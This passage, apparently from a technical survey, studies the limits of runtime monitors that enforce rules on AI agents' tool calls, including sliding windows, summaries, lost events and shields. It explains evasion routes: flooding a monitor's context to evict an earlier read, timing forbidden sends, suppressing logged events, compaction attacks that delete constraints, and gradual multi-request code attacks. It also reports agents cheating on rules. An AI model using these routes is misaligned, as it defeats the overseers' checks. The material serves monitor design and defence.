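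One mechanism that the 2023 study analyses is *attention dilution*, in which the relevant event loses weight as the trace gets longer. Soft attention makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Suppose the latest decision always scores 5 points higher than every other event. In a trace of n events, its share of the weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

This is about 60% for 100 events, 13% for 1,000 and 1.5% for 10,000. The weights that worked during training may therefore fail on longer traces, even though the latest decision still has the highest score. A compiled monitor avoids this problem because it overwrites its bit at each decision and never searches the earlier trace.

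### Checking a trained transformer exactly

Tests cannot cover every trace, so one might want to prove that a trained transformer never accepts a forbidden one. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this can be difficult for hard-attention transformers. They prove that some of these transformers correspond to finite automata that are doubly exponentially larger. Even deciding whether such a transformer accepts any sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

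A general method for checking a transformer against a rule would also have to solve this problem, because one possible rule forbids every sequence. The result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may be much easier to check. But it means that a transformer that can represent a rule in very few weights may still be far from meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

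## Rules that a limited memory of events cannot enforce

### Two histories with the same view

A monitor often decides without the complete trace. It may keep only the last few hundred events, a list of the files the target has opened, or a summary of a long transcript. A monitor's *view* is the part or summary of the history that it uses to decide.

Suppose a rule forbids an action after one history and permits it after another, but the monitor sees the same thing after both. The monitor then has to treat the two histories alike. If it allows the action, it misses a violation after the first history, and if it blocks the action, it does so wrongly after the second. A monitor that blocks at random with probability p misses the violation with probability 1 − p after the first history and blocks wrongly with probability p after the second, so the two error probabilities add up to 1. This is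 true however the monitor reaches its verdict, whether it is a two-line program, a recurrent network or the most capable language model.

If no two histories conflict in this way, each view has one correct verdict for each action, so some monitor limited to these views can enforce the rule exactly.

### A lower bound on errors

Usually only some of the forbidden actions share a view with permitted ones. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a bound that covers these intermediate cases. Let P be the distribution of views at moments when the target attempts a permitted action, and Q the distribution when it attempts a forbidden one. The *total variation distance* TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of views. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For every monitor,

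missed-violation rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

To prove this, let B be the set of views on which the monitor blocks. The missed-violation rate is 1 − Q(B) and the false-block rate is P(B), so their sum is

1 − (Q(B) − P(B)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

because no set of views has a larger difference than TV(P, Q). A monitor that decides at random is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the bound holds for it too. A monitor that blocks exactly the views that are more likely under Q than under P reaches the bound.

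For example, suppose a monitor for the read-send rule keeps the last 100 events, and the target writes at least 100 notes before every permitted send. In 30% of forbidden sends, the latest read is more than 100 events old and the monitor sees only notes, while in the other 70% it sees a read. The total variation distance is then 0.7, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%. A monitor that blocks a send only when it sees a read misses 30% of violations and blocks no permitted sends. If it also blocks sends after 100 notes, it catches every violation but stops every permitted send.

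The 30% depends on the target's behavior, which can change. If the target waited 100 events before every forbidden send, the total variation distance in the example would fall to 0, and the monitor would do no better than a coin flip.

The bound limits what any monitor can achieve with a given view, but a particular monitor may do much worse. Xu tested this with an assistant that serves several customers and may give one customer another's data. The monitor read a request for a personal detail and the assistant's answer, then judged whether the answer was a leak. In one version, the correct and leaked values came from the same pool in random order, so the total variation distance was 0 and no monitor could beat 50%. All nine language models scored about 50%. In another version, the leaked value was the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored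 100% on these cases, but the models averaged 60.9%.

Adding a one-sentence question to the prompt, about whether the value was of the right kind, raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The question made no difference where the total variation distance was 0. When the models could answer "cannot verify", they did so in only 12.6% of undecidable cases, where they lacked the necessary information. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless answers. These models are several generations old, so current ones may use the available information better, but the bound applies to them too.

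### Keeping the last k events

A monitor with a *sliding window* keeps the last k events and drops the oldest one whenever a new one arrives. All three example rules defeat it, however large k is:

| Rule | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Read-send | read, k writes, send | write, k writes, send |
| Approval | revoke, k writes, send | approve, k writes, send |
| Switch | toggle, k writes, send | write, k writes, send |

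In every row, the monitor's window just before the send contains only k writes. With four kinds of event, a window of 1,000 events takes 2,000 bits of memory, yet it cannot replace the one bit that each rule's automaton needs. The automaton updates its bit when the relevant event happens, whereas the window discards that event after k more, even if the rule still depends on it.

A filter that forwards only relevant events helps with two of the rules. If the window receives only reads, it needs just one place to enforce the read-send rule. For the approval rule, the window can hold the latest decision. The filter doesn't make the switch rule enforceable, because that rule depends on whether the number of toggles is even or odd, and a window with k places contains k toggles after either k or k + 1 of them.

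A monitor with a window of recent events can enforce a rule with a bounded delay. For "no send within five events after a read", it needs exactly the last five events. With only four, it couldn't distinguish a read followed by four writes from five writes.

Rewriting a rule in this form can make it enforceable. For example, approvals could expire after 50 events, so that a send needs an approval among the last 50 events and no later revocation. Every trace that complies with this stricter rule also complies with the original approval rule, so a monitor with a window of 50 events can enforce the original soundly. However, the supervisor must renew approvals during long runs, and the monitor will block an agent whose approval has expired even when the original rule would allow the send.

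The read-send rule is harder to adapt. Letting reads expire would weaken the rule, because the target could wait for a read to expire and then send. To stay sound, the monitor would have to block a send after any k writes, since an earlier read might have dropped out of the window. That would also stop many runs that had never read a protected file.

### Keeping the set of past events

In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004), Fong studied monitors that record which events have occurred, but not in what order or how often. He calls them *shallow history automata*. They are security automata whose state is a set of events, and the automaton adds each event it permits to the set.

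Fong uses a rule over four events, a, b, c and d, to show that such an automaton is weaker than a general security automaton. The rule permits only the sequences abcd and badc and their beginnings, so c must follow ab and d must follow ba. But the automaton's state is the set {a, b} in both cases. It has to allow both c and d from that state to avoid blocking a permitted sequence, so it also accepts abdc and bacd.

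Some well-known security policies need only the set of past events. The *Chinese Wall* policy keeps consultants from advising a company when they have inside knowledge of a competitor. Each file belongs to a company, and each company belongs to a class of competitors. A consultant may open a file if they have already opened one from the same company, or have opened none from any company in that class. A consultant who has seen an oil company's files may go on to a bank's files, but not to those of another oil company. The order of the earlier visits makes no difference. A sliding window that covers only the last k events would fail, because a consultant could open k files at the bank, after which the window would no longer include the first oil company's files, and then move on to the second oil company.

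Fong gives several other examples. In one, the system infers a program's type from what the program does. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. In another, reading an untrustworthy file lowers a program's level of trust, and from then on it may not write to files with a higher level. The program's level depends only on its starting level and which files it has read.

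The automaton can enforce only one of the three example rules, the read-send rule. Before a send, it checks whether its set contains a read. Fong uses a rule of this form, "b is forbidden if a has occurred", in one of his proofs. The automaton cannot enforce the approval rule because "approve, revoke" and "revoke, approve" produce the same set, but the rule allows a send only after the second sequence. It cannot enforce the switch rule because one toggle and two toggles produce the same set.

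A monitor that stores only the set of past events also cannot enforce Galletta's rule against stealing SSH keys. The rule applies only if the process read the key before it connected to the other machine, and the set does not record the order of events.

The choice of events also affects which rules can be enforced. Fong points out that if every event carries its position in the trace, the set contains the complete order, so the automaton can enforce any rule that a security automaton can. Such a set is a full log, and it grows for as long as the target runs.

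### What makes one view better than another

Fong extends this analysis to any view that a monitor can update using only the old view and the latest event. Two histories with the same view must therefore still share a view after the same event is added to both. Sliding windows, sets of past events and the states of automata all have this property.

He proves that a view that separates more histories can enforce more rules. Views range from the whole history to nothing at all, in which case the monitor judges each action in isolation. Many views in between are not comparable, because each separates some histories that the other merges. Programs in Java, for example, can use *stack inspection*, which grants or denies access according to which functions are currently running. Stack inspection can forbid an action while a certain function is running but not after it has finished, so it cannot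 enforce the read-send rule. A monitor that keeps only the set of past events can enforce that rule, but it cannot limit a ban to the time a function is running.

The set and the sliding window are not comparable either:

| Rule | Last k events | Set of past events | One well-chosen bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-send | no | yes | yes |
| Approval | no | no | yes |
| Switch | no | no | yes |
| No send directly after a read | yes | no | yes |
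| Chinese Wall | no | yes | no |

The last row needs more than one bit because, even with only two competing companies, the monitor has to distinguish "neither", "the first" and "the second".

Fong also lets the automaton remove events from its set, which makes it considerably stronger. For the approval rule, the automaton can delete the approval when a revocation occurs and add it back at the next approval. For the switch rule, it can respond to each toggle by adding the toggle event to the set if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. The set then stores the one bit that these rules require. Deletion helps here because the rule determines which event is removed, whereas a sliding window always removes the oldest.

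Even with forgetting, the automaton cannot enforce every rule. For example, if the only events are sends and writes, it cannot enforce a limit of ten sends per run. Enforcing that limit requires distinguishing eleven situations, from no sends to ten, but two kinds of event form only four different sets.

### Keeping a bounded history

*Execution Monitoring Enforcement Under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi, *Information and Computation*, 2008) limits how much a monitor can store without prescribing what it stores. The state of its *bounded history automaton* is a history of at most k events. This history may be an abstraction of the past, so it need not be the latest k events.

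A bounded history automaton can enforce all three example rules with room for a single event, provided it can choose which event to store. For the read-send rule it stores the read, and for the approval rule it stores the latest decision. For the switch rule it stores a toggle after an odd number of toggles and nothing after an even number. A sliding window always keeps the most recent events, so it cannot enforce any of these rules, whatever its size.

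Talhi and colleagues show that raising the bound on the history's length enlarges the class of enforceable rules, so the classes form a strict hierarchy. A higher bound gives the monitor more states. If the only events are sends and writes, there are three histories of at most one event: the empty one, a send and a write. A rule that permits at most three sends has to distinguish four situations (zero, one, two or three sends so far), so it needs a longer history. A bound of two gives seven histories, which is enough for this rule.

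They also relate these automata to *locally testable* properties, a class from automata theory. Each such property has a fixed number k, and whether a sequence complies depends only on its first k − 1 events, its last k − 1 events, and which blocks of k consecutive events occur in it. How often a block occurs and in what order the blocks come make no difference.

The simplest locally testable rules are lists of forbidden blocks. "No send directly after a read" forbids the block "read, send", and a monitor needs only a sliding window to enforce it. Other locally testable rules need a longer memory. "A run may contain reads or sends, but not both" depends only on which events occur, so it is locally testable with k = 1. A sliding window cannot enforce it, because the first read may have left the window long before a send occurs. A bounded history automaton can enforce it by storing whichever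 of the two events came first.

None of the three example rules is locally testable. For the read-send rule, compare these two traces:

- k writes, read, k writes, send, k writes
- k writes, send, k writes, read, k writes

The two sequences begin and end in the same way and contain the same blocks of length k, but only the first breaks the rule. Swapping an approval and a revocation in the same way gives a similar pair for the approval rule, and adding a second toggle with k writes around it gives one for the switch rule.

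### Transcripts that outgrow the context

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. When a transcript no longer fits, the simplest solution is to cut off the beginning, which leaves the monitor with a sliding window. The number of events in the window varies, because a click may take up 20 tokens and a web page 10,000. If the monitor keeps the last 100,000 tokens, an agent can push an earlier read out of the window by opening ten long pages. Cutting the middle of the transcript instead has the same weakness, since the read may be in the part that was cut.

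*Transcript-Managed Transformers* (Salishev, 2026) studies a fixed-precision transformer running inside a program that can only append to such a transcript. At each step, the model receives the new input and a fixed number of the latest blocks of text, and the program keeps a control state with finitely many values. Salishev proves that these systems can compute exactly what finite automata with output can.

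In one direction of the proof, a block that has left the visible part never returns, so the next step depends only on the control state, the visible blocks and the new input. The control state and visible blocks have finitely many combinations, which can serve as the states of a finite automaton. In the other direction, the control state alone can simulate any finite automaton.

The theorem is consistent with the failure of sliding windows, even though all three example rules have finite automata. The theorem's monitor has a control state, which can carry the necessary bit from one step to the next. A monitor without a control state can do the same by writing down its state after every event. A sliding-window monitor can do neither, because it receives only the target's latest events.

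Enlarging the window does not extend the class of tasks these systems can perform, because an automaton can treat the whole window as a single symbol from a larger alphabet. Adding a fixed number of agents that append and copy visible text does not extend it either. A system that replaces old text with a summary of limited size also remains finite-state, as long as the system never reloads the discarded text.

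Finite automata cannot enforce some rules. For example, suppose each approval permits one send and unused approvals can accumulate without limit. A finite automaton would need a different state for every possible number of unused approvals. An ordinary program can enforce this rule with a counter, which in practice never gets too large to store.

Salishev adds an operation that deletes the newest block and makes the one before it visible again. With this operation, a system with one transcript can recognise the deterministic context-free languages, which include correctly nested brackets, and a system with two can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. A monitor that can search a complete log exactly is also free of the finite-state limit, though it still has to look up the right entry.

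### Running summaries

Many AI agents handle long transcripts by *compaction*. When the context is nearly full, a model writes a summary, and the agent continues from the summary alone. A monitor that follows the agent for hours might do the same. Its input would then be the latest summary and the events since.

A summary can in principle keep the information a rule needs, as a bounded history automaton does. For the read-send rule, "The agent has read the salary file" is enough. But each new summary is based on the previous one, so once a summary omits the read, later summaries cannot recover it. Two runs that differ only in that read could give the monitor the same view from that point on.

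*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents' own summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild existing programs without copying the originals, deriving their versions from them, or using the internet. These three rules appeared only in the first message. Another language model checked how many of the rules each summary still contained.

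| Compaction | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |

The instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The rise in the table may come partly from the mix of models, if the ones that summarised most often also omitted the most rules. The omissions do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

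In a second test, Salle and colleagues examined 44 coding sessions with real users and found 269 constraints that the users had stated before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge. It omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information needed to continue the task, which seldom includes prohibitions. They also cite an earlier test, COMPINT, in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", a form of the approval rule, survived compaction about 17% of the time.

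These figures concern rules in agents' summaries. A monitor can avoid losing its rule because its operator can add the rule to every prompt. The record of past events is harder to protect because nobody knows at the start which files the agent will read, so the summariser has to record each relevant event as it happens. If it mainly keeps what helps with the task, it may well omit a file that the agent opened once and no longer needs. An operator can reduce this risk by telling the summariser which events the rule depends on.

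An attacker can also try to influence the summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes a "Compaction-Eviction Attack", in which an attacker biases the compaction so that it deletes a legitimate constraint. The same attack may work on a monitor's summaries of events, since they are based on text that the agent wrote or fetched.

### Monitors on long transcripts

A context large enough for the whole transcript removes the problem of identical views, but the monitor still has to use the information in that transcript. *Slipstream* (2026) cites findings that language models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it contains all the relevant information, with reported drops between 13.9% and 85%.

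Xu tested seven language models as monitors on synthetic agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, again with possible leaks between customers. When the monitor saw only one run, the transcript did not contain the answer, and the average score stayed close to 50% at every length. When the monitor also received a second run with another customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two, the models averaged 86.3% at 16 turns. As transcripts grew longer, two of the seven models got worse, by up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved. An operator therefore has to test the particular model at the lengths it will face. The longest transcripts, at 64 turns, are short compared with agent runs that last for hours.

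Xu also cites a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, in which an attacker spreads a harmful change to a program over several *pull requests* (proposals to change shared code). The attacker could still evade monitors that were given more of the accumulated history. A monitor that kept a record of suspicious links between the requests did substantially better. As part of a group of monitors, it cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

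## Missing, delayed and misread events

Even a monitor with perfect memory can have an inaccurate record, because events may go missing, arrive late or be mislabeled. If two histories produce the same record but require different verdicts, no monitor can judge both correctly. Limited memory causes the same problem. But an enforcer that tracks its uncertainty about what happened can at least be designed to favor one kind of error over another.

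### Tracking every possible state

Suppose an enforcer for the read-send rule controls every send, but its record of reads has a gap because someone switched logging off. The ordinary machine stays in its current state during the gap. A more careful version keeps the set of all states that the complete history could have led to. When an event arrives, it applies the machine's transition to every state in the set. When a gap occurs, it adds every state that unrecorded events could lead to from those already in the set.

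| Next entry in the record | Possible states afterwards | Would a send comply? |
|---|---|---|
| write | no file read | yes |
| gap | no file read, file read | perhaps |
| write | no file read, file read | perhaps |
| read | file read | no |

A machine with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the careful version is also a finite automaton. For the read-send rule it needs only the three sets in the table.

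How long the uncertainty lasts depends on the rule. Under the read-send rule, only a recorded read ends it, and after that every send is forbidden. Under the approval rule, the next recorded approval or revocation ends it. Under the switch rule, a recorded toggle swaps the two possible states, so the uncertainty lasts for the rest of the run unless the enforcer determines how many toggles the gap contained.

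While the set contains both states, the enforcer has two options:

- **Block whenever a violation is possible.** This is sound, because the true state is always in the set. It is not transparent, because after a gap that contained only harmless events, the enforcer blocks every later send.
- **Block only when a violation is certain.** This never stops a permitted send, but it is unsound, because the gap may have contained a read.

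Bauer, Goré and Tiu (2009), in *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring*, draw the same distinction for online trading, where a record may show that a buyer paid but not how much. They ask whether a history satisfies a policy for some or all possible values of the unknown amounts. Requiring compliance for all values corresponds to the first option above.

### Noticing that an event is missing

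Both options work only if the enforcer detects the gap. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats an incomplete stream as complete may miss violations or report false ones.

A monitor can detect missing events if the events are numbered. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to systems in which several machines report to one monitor. If events 7 and 9 arrive without event 8, event 8 is missing. Numbering alone does not reveal the loss of a machine's last event, because no higher number follows it. Each machine therefore also sends a regular summary with the highest number it has used, and the monitor uses a clock to flag any machine whose summaries stop.

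Kekatos and colleagues also prove that such a monitor sometimes has to output "unknown", because at the deadline for its verdict it has received the same messages whether an attacker deleted the report of a decisive event or the event never happened.

They tested their method on a simulated surveillance swarm of four robots. In nine incidents, a central monitor without these checks wrongly reported that all was well three times, and the new method never did. A further test compared what the robots report, over runs with no fault, a deleted event and a jammed robot:

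| Reports sent | Bytes per robot and period | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| all events and summaries | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| all events, no summaries | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| summaries only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

Leaving out the summaries reduced traffic by less than 7% and produced 25 false all-clears. The proofs assume that an attacker can suppress events but cannot forge or alter them. The program that executes an AI agent's tool calls should therefore supply the numbers, since the agent could leave a call out of its own log.

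### The chance of an unseen read

Blocking sends after every gap is disruptive if gaps are common, for instance because the monitor skips events to save time. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) replaces the set of possible states with a probability for each state. It describes the target with a *hidden Markov model*, in which the target moves between states that the monitor cannot observe, and each state produces events with certain probabilities. An algorithm learns these probabilities from complete traces.

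The monitor keeps a weight α(i, m) for every combination of a target state i and a machine state m. When event o arrives, it computes

new α(j, n) = b(j, o) × Σ α(i, m) × A(i, j)

Here A(i, j) is the probability that the target moves from state i to state j, and b(j, o) is the probability that state j produces event o. The sum covers every i and every machine state m from which o leads to n. For a gap of one event, the monitor adds up the results for all events that could have filled it. For a longer gap, the monitor repeats this step. If it doesn't know the gap's length, it weights the results for each possible length by the probability of that length. Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

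Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target is equally likely to start out researching or drafting, and switches between the two with probability 0.2 at each step. It reads half the time and writes half the time while researching, and only writes while drafting. No read has occurred so far. One event then goes missing, and the next recorded event is a write.

| Target | Machine | Weight after the gap | Weight after the write |
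|---|---|---|---|
| researching | file read | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| researching | no file read | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| drafting | file read | 0 | 0.05 |
| drafting | no file read | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The first entry in the last column, 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10, is for a target that read a file, kept researching and then wrote. The chance of an unseen read is 25% immediately after the gap. It falls to (0.10 + 0.05) / 0.75 = 20% after the write, because the write makes it more likely that the target was drafting all along.

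If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false block, the enforcer should block a send once the chance of an unseen read exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The estimate here is 20%, so it would block. But that estimate applies only if the target behaves as it did in the training traces. If the target reads protected files exactly when nobody is recording, the true chance is 100%.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using the rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. They generated 200 traces, trained the model on half of them and hid 47% of the events. They grouped the test traces by estimated probability of compliance and compared each group's estimate with the share of its traces that actually complied. The average difference was 2 percentage points, versus 31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

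The test conditions were favourable because the monitor was given the position and length of each gap and the command it concerned. The result also describes groups of runs, so an estimate of 60% can be exactly right for a group without determining the verdict on any single run.

### Shields with an incomplete view

A shield also needs the current state to determine which actions are safe. In the vehicle example without wind, suppose the sensor reports position 2 but not whether the speed is 1 or 2. Holding the speed is safe at speed 1, but at speed 2 it leads to a state from which the vehicle cannot stop in time, so the shield must allow only braking. It can then work out the earlier speed from the next position reading, because the vehicle stays at 2 if its speed was 1 and reaches 3 if its speed was 2.

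There may be no action that is safe in every possible state, so a shield can't rely on allowing only such actions. Suppose a robot has to turn in one of two identical-looking corridors, one with a drop on the left and the other with a drop on the right. Each corridor has a safe turn, but the robot can't tell which corridor it is in, and neither turn is safe in both. The shield has to keep the robot out of this situation, so it must solve the game over sets of states.

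Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, shield reinforcement learners by tracking the set of states the agent could be in. After each action, the shield computes every state that could follow from the current set and discards those that do not fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every set that might result. Like an ordinary shield, it needs a model that includes every possible transition, but it does not need the transition probabilities. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must exclude transitions that never happen.

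Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks, such as crossing a field of traps from an uncertain starting point. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation for one learning algorithm, which trained for 5,000 episodes on each task.

| Use of the shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| throughout | 0 | 0 |
| removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
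| phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents that received the set of possible states as an extra input but had no shield still broke the rules. The set lists the states an agent may be in, but the agent still has to learn which actions lead to violations later.

The shield's caution can keep an agent from reaching its goal. In one task, a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might run out. When episodes were very short, unshielded agents often reached the goal by taking the risk, and shielded ones never did. This disadvantage faded as episodes got longer. In another task, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving, so when the shield blocked two of its moves, it could find out where its pursuer was. An enforcer for tool calls could likewise offer a way to resolve the uncertainty instead of just refusing the call.

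### Late observations

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) studies shields that receive the state of the surroundings several steps late. The shield stores the actions taken since the last observed state and accounts for every state they could have led to. It requires an upper limit on the delay and observations that arrive in order.

For the vehicle without wind, delay does no harm, because the shield can calculate the current state from the last reported state and the actions since. With wind, that calculation gives several possible states. Suppose the latest report put the vehicle at position 1 with speed 1, and it has held its speed for one step since then. It is now at position 2 or, after a gust, at position 3. Holding again would be safe from position 2, but from position 3 a second gust could push the vehicle to position 5. The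 shield therefore requires braking even if no gust came.

The algorithm computes such a shield by solving the game first without delay, then with a delay of one step, and so on. A state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it early. Computing a shield that protects pedestrians from a simulated car took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. The car never broke the safety rule in the tests.

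Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the effect of delay in a grid world where a robot collects treasures and must not collide with a child who chases it. They averaged the figures over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Delay in steps | Interventions by the shield | Treasures collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 107.5 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 114.1 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 122.0 | 26.8 |

A delay of three steps increased the interventions by about a third and reduced the treasures by 37%.

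An enforcer for tool calls can often avoid this problem by waiting. If reads reach the log up to a second late, the enforcer can hold each send for a second and then decide from a complete record. This works for an agent that makes one call at a time, because the agent cannot read anything while it waits for the send to return. It works less well for the approval rule, because the supervisor may revoke the approval while the send is on hold. A simple solution is to define the rule so that a revocation takes effect when it reaches the enforcer.

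### Misread events

A *labeller* is the component that turns raw behaviour into the events a rule refers to. For example, it may have to decide whether a command that copies a whole folder counts as reading a protected file. A missing event leaves a gap in a numbered log, but a misread event looks like any other, so the machine moves to the wrong state without warning.

Under the read-send rule, if the labeller misses a read, the machine stays in "no file read" and the enforcer allows every send until the labeller recognises another read. If the labeller mistakes a harmless event for a read, the machine moves to "file read" and never leaves, so the enforcer blocks every send for the rest of the run. As with mistakes in a written state, an error under the approval rule lasts until the next correctly labelled approval or revocation, while an error under the switch rule lasts until a second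 error reverses it.

To see how much this matters, suppose the labeller recognises every real read, decision and toggle, but mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for a read, a revocation or a toggle, depending on the rule. Suppose also that the errors are independent, that one event in 20 is a real decision under the approval rule, and that the latest real decision was an approval. The chance that the machine is in the wrong state is then:

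| Rule | After 100 events | After 1,000 events | After 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-send (no real read so far) | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Approval | about 2% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Switch | 9% | 43% | 50% |

The same labeller may be good enough for the approval rule but useless for the read-send rule on long runs. The labeller's accuracy on single events is therefore not enough to judge an enforcer that depends on it.

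If the labeller can mark an event as uncertain, the enforcer can track two states, one in which the event was a read and one in which it was not. It can also store the event that last changed the machine's state, so that when it blocks a send, a person has to check only that record and can reset the machine if the label was wrong. A language model that rereads the whole transcript before each send has no stored state to correct, but it may misread the same passage the same way every time.

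### A learned circuit with a value for "unknown"

An ordinary recurrent network has no separate value for a missing input. If a sensor fails, the network uses whatever number replaces the reading, and its verdict may flip from unsafe to safe. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network that becomes a logic circuit after training. Every value in the circuit is −1 (false), +1 (true) or 0 (unknown).

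The design follows Kleene's three-valued logic, in which "false and unknown" is false, because the unknown part cannot change the result, but "true and unknown" is unknown. During training, each unit computes a smooth polynomial of two inputs. Afterwards, an algorithm replaces each unit with a gate, a table that gives an output for each of the nine input combinations. Of the 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates, 197 are *information-monotone*. If a known input to such a gate becomes unknown, the output may become unknown too, but it cannot switch between true and false.

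Damera and colleagues prove two results for circuits made entirely of information-monotone gates:

- Losing an input can only make the outputs less definite. It cannot reverse a verdict.
- If none of the gates has a constant output, a circuit whose inputs and memory are all unknown answers only "unknown".

Both results cover a single step. Since the memory is another input to the next step, the first result can be applied again at each later step.

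The trained circuits did not fully meet this condition. Most information-monotone gates pass on an unknown input regardless of the other input, so a circuit built freely from them tends to lose its memory. Damera and colleagues therefore aimed for 17 gates that also keep the memory stable, but only 76% to 86% of the trained circuits' gates were among these. How well these circuits handle lost inputs therefore has to be tested.

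The tests used 816 simulated paths through a maze and six rules about reaching a goal safely within a few steps. The monitors predicted whether the coming steps would satisfy the rule. The table shows averages over the six rules, and the last column gives the share of verdicts that were not reversed when one input became unknown.

| Monitor | Correct verdicts | Not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation of the data so far | 38.2% | – |
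| Ordinary recurrent network | 71.4% | 91.3% |
| Three-valued circuit, labels from exact data | 69.8% | 91.7% |
| Three-valued circuit, labels from rounded data | 64.0% | 96.7% |

For the last row, Damera and colleagues rounded the inputs to true, false or unknown before computing the training labels. A label was therefore "unknown" wherever the rounded inputs left the outcome open, which trained the circuit to abstain but made it less accurate. On one example path, this circuit output "unknown" after losing all its inputs. The circuit trained on labels from exact data never did, and on average that circuit was hardly more robust than the ordinary network.

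An enforcer could not rely on verdicts that are wrong about a third of the time, although predicting the next few steps is harder than checking a rule about the past. For the three example rules, a compiled monitor can provide the full guarantee without training. If it runs in Kleene's logic, a gap changes "once read" from false to unknown, and a recorded read changes it to true, as in the version that tracks sets of states. Neither kind of monitor protects against misread events, because these arrive as true or false rather than unknown.

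### Acting on "unknown"

When the record of events is complete, the verdict "unknown" means only that the run could still break the rule later, so the enforcer has no reason to intervene. If events are missing, the same verdict can mean that the next send may already be forbidden, and the enforcer must then decide whether to allow or block it.

If the missing information is available, the enforcer should get it before deciding. It can hold the send while it checks the file server's log or asks a supervisor. If that isn't possible, the choice between blocking and allowing depends on which error does more harm. Nobody can recall a confidential file once it has been sent, so an enforcer for the read-send rule should normally block the send.

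Whether the enforcer allows or blocks sends when it is unsure also determines what an attacker gains by suppressing events. If it allows them, an attacker can get a confidential file out by deleting one read from the record. If it blocks them, the attacker can only stop the target from working. The operator will probably notice a target that can no longer send anything, but a leak after a deleted read looks like an ordinary send in the log.

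## What statistical guarantees promise about a whole run

### From single decisions to whole runs

A learned monitor sometimes gives the wrong verdict even with a complete record of events, and tests usually report an error rate per decision. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define this error as the probability that a network is wrong on an input drawn from its *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs it meets in use. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has an equivalent measure, the probability of failing on a random demand. Bensalem and colleagues consider a perfect learned model unlikely for any real task, because failures are too easy to find, so they aim for statistical guarantees.

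An operator wants to know whether a whole run will be safe. Suppose the monitor misses each forbidden action independently with probability ε, and refuses the others without ending the run. If the target makes n forbidden attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
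| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the monitor may miss only about one attempt in 100,000.

In practice, misses are often dependent. With a miss rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts per run, the chance of at least one miss in a run can be between 0.1% and 100%. It is 0.1% if the monitor misses every attempt in one run out of 1,000 and none in the others. This could happen under the read-send rule if the monitor's hidden state occasionally loses the read at the start of a run. The chance is 100% if the target tries the same 1,000 variants of a message in every run and the monitor always misses one of them. Both cases average one miss per run, so the error rate per decision alone doesn't determine how many runs are safe.

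An enforcer that ends the run at its first block avoids this compounding within a run. A violation then occurs only if the monitor misses the first forbidden attempt, which happens with probability ε. Over many runs the formula applies again, with n as the number of runs that contain a forbidden attempt. But false blocks also end runs. If the monitor blocks 1% of permitted actions, each independently, only 37% of compliant runs get past 100 actions.

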